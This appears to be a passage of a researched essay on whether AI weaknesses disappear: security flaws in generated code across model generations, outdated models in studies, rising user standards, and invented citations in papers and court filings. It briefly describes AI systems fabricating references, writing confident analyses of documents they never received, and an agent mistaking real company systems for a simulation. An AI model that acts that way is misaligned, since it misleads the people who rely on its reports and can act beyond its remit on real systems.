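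How much this matters depends on how the weakness was repaired. Letter-counting improved partly because models learned to spell a word out before answering, and that habit should help with many tasks nobody has thought to test. KataGo's practice on rings of stones helped much less with rings it had not practised on. Comparing famous weaknesses with equally old but obscure ones would help show which kind of repair is more common. Queen and Zou's sample doesn't allow this comparison, because all of its findings are widely cited. Humanity's First Exam shows that people who look for easy questions can still find hundreds that recent models sometimes get wrong.

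Widely cited findings may also have been exaggerated from the start. Suppose ten teams measure a bias whose true size is 20 percentage points. Their estimates vary by chance, and the team that gets 40 points attracts the most attention. When someone repeats the experiment, e comes out at about 0.5, although no model has changed. The panel of 20 models helps distinguish exaggeration from real improvement. If the original effect was exaggerated, it should look weak in the oldest models as well as the newest. If models have improved, the effect should shrink from the oldest to the newest.

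The most serious problem is that a list of old findings can't include weaknesses that first appear in new models. Nobody could have discovered in 2023 that an agent working alone for ten hours might mistake a real company's systems for a simulation, because no agent could work alone for that long. If researchers discover weaknesses at a steady rate, then

number of current known weaknesses = (number discovered per year) × (average lifetime in years)

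If researchers discovered 40 weaknesses a year and each lasted 15 months on average, there would always be about 50 known weaknesses, even though every one eventually disappeared. The total would fall only if weaknesses became rarer or developers fixed them faster.

However, frontier models may have lost more of these weaknesses than the verdicts suggest, because the trend lines include small, cheap models, which tend to lag behind the best ones. The record is good evidence that developers can remove most faults once they know about them, including many that critics thought were permanent, but it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found.

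### Security flaws in generated code

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, avoid the problem of exaggerated early findings by giving old and new models the same test. They followed seven families of models through three generations each. They had each of 32 models write 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks, 380,800 programs in all. The tasks involve 31 types of security weakness, but the prompts do not mention security.

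Each program faced two tests. One checked whether it did its job, and the other attacked it with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The "gap" is the share of programs that work but fail the security test:

gap = (share that work) − (share that work and are secure)

The table shows this gap for the main models from two companies. The figures for the first two generations are approximate because they are calculated from the reported changes.

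| | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro) | 31% | 24% | 28% |

In every family, the newest model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did, but none closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. Google's models seem to have made almost no progress on this gap, partly because it counts insecure programs as a share of all programs, including broken ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94%. Among the programs that worked, the insecure share fell from about 45% to about 30%. A programmer who keeps only the working code would be noticeably safer with the newer model, but would still end up with many insecure programs.

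Some weaknesses hardly changed. In every model family and generation, nearly all the working programs the models wrote were vulnerable to log injection. A program with this flaw copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. Since separately developed models produce the same flaw, using one model to check another's code might not catch it.

Other weaknesses returned or appeared for the first time. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code vulnerable to integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any of the other newest models. Greater sophistication seems to have caused another weakness. Earlier models, including GPT-4o, solved one task with a plain text search. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek instead treated the user's search term as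 a regular expression, a compact code for describing patterns. This lets an attacker enter a pattern that ties up the computer.

The models could often write secure code even when their first attempt was insecure. With 50 attempts at each task, the gap narrowed in every family because at least one attempt was more likely to be secure. The programming language also mattered. When a task involved checking a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library reads a signed token only if the programmer names the signing method, which prevents the mistake regardless of the model.

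All these models came out before September 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Even so, results rose and fell within model families, which is a reason to be careful with trend lines. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models, because an upgrade that is better overall can bring back an old flaw.

### New studies of old models

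Research can make current AI look more error-prone than it is, because studies often test models that are out of date by the time of publication. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model tested, measured at publication, more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell modestly in 2026. By 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had an identifiable successor appeared after that successor was released. Gabashvili also cites an analysis of 5,343 medical publications, in which the newest model tested was a median of 14.2 months old. People who build software with AI switch to new models much faster. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports that most AI traffic in data from the web company Vercel goes to models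 less than two months old.

Faster peer review would solve only part of this problem. Among journal articles published after the model they tested had a successor, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. Models in preprints were 109 days younger at submission than those in journal articles, after adjustment for the year and the source of the records. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited one study whose model was about 21 days old at publication and another whose model was about 639 days old.

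Turner gives the example of a paper, published in PLOS One in April 2026, which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The study tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Its authors acknowledge this limitation, and Turner does not object to the study's design, but a reader who sees only the conclusion would get the wrong idea of what AI could do in 2026.

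A finding about an old model may still be true. As Gabashvili points out, the release of a newer model doesn't show that it does better on the same task, and some of Queen and Zou's findings held up. Results from old models can also make AI look safer than it is. GPT-4o never wrote code that read past the end of a block of data, a type of memory error, but OpenAI's newest models in the security study sometimes did.

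### Users' rising standards

People's own experience can also mislead them, because they become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". All the votes were on models that stayed fixed at one version, so the models could not have caused any change in people's verdicts on the same pair.

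The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, increasing in every pair. Voters did not change their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level in 2024.

Both can be true in a simple model where a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below some standard, and otherwise picks the better one. Raising the standard leads to more rejections but doesn't change how the two answers compare.

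Chen and colleagues found the same rise among returning voters, at 1.90 points a month, which suggests that a change in who was voting didn't cause it. The rise also remained when they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. These checks are useful but imperfect. The researchers identified voters by internet address, which several people can share, and they had labels for the questions but not the text, so they could have missed some increase in difficulty. The data also end in 2024.

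Across the whole site, voters' higher standards almost cancelled out the improvement in models. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Surveys that ask people whether AI makes too many mistakes could therefore give similar results year after year even as the models improve.

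Rising standards may also explain some complaints that a model has got worse since its release. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the pseudonymous developer NinjaHawk (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 had declined by giving it the same 78 questions every day, chosen because it sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. It scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. These differences are within the range expected by chance, although a test of this size could miss a decline of two or three points.

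### Fewer errors per answer, more errors in total

Models can make more mistakes in total even as they become more accurate, because people use them more. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models became popular. The paper conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The invented references disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars, so they may reinforce an existing bias.

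Courts have had the same trouble with filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports more than 2,000 court cases with sanctions over AI errors by October 2026. The figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide. Some of any increase in such counts probably comes from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented cases. Counts also lag behind the technology, since a ruling may concern a filing written months earlier with a model that was already old.

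The total number of invented citations that get into filings is

(citations that chatbots supply) × (share invented) × (share of inventions that nobody catches)

A model's developers mainly influence the second term. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the total can rise even if that term falls sharply.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that chatbots supply to lawyers | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
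| Share invented | 20% | 1% |
| Share of inventions that nobody catches | 10% | 30% |
| Invented citations in filings | 2,000 | 30,000 |

The later model is 20 times as accurate, but 15 times as many invented citations reach the courts. The third term rises in this example because lawyers who have seen a hundred correct citations in a row may stop looking them up. There is some evidence of such complacency among programmers. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which novices overestimated the reliability of AI output and spent less time checking it.

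The rate of invented references matters more to a lawyer choosing between models, while the total number matters more to a judge or to an editor whose journal depends on other people's references. Courts and journals could largely stop invented references without further progress in AI by having software look up every citation and return the document if one did not exist. This check would not catch a filing that misdescribes a real case, because someone, or some system, would have to read the case.
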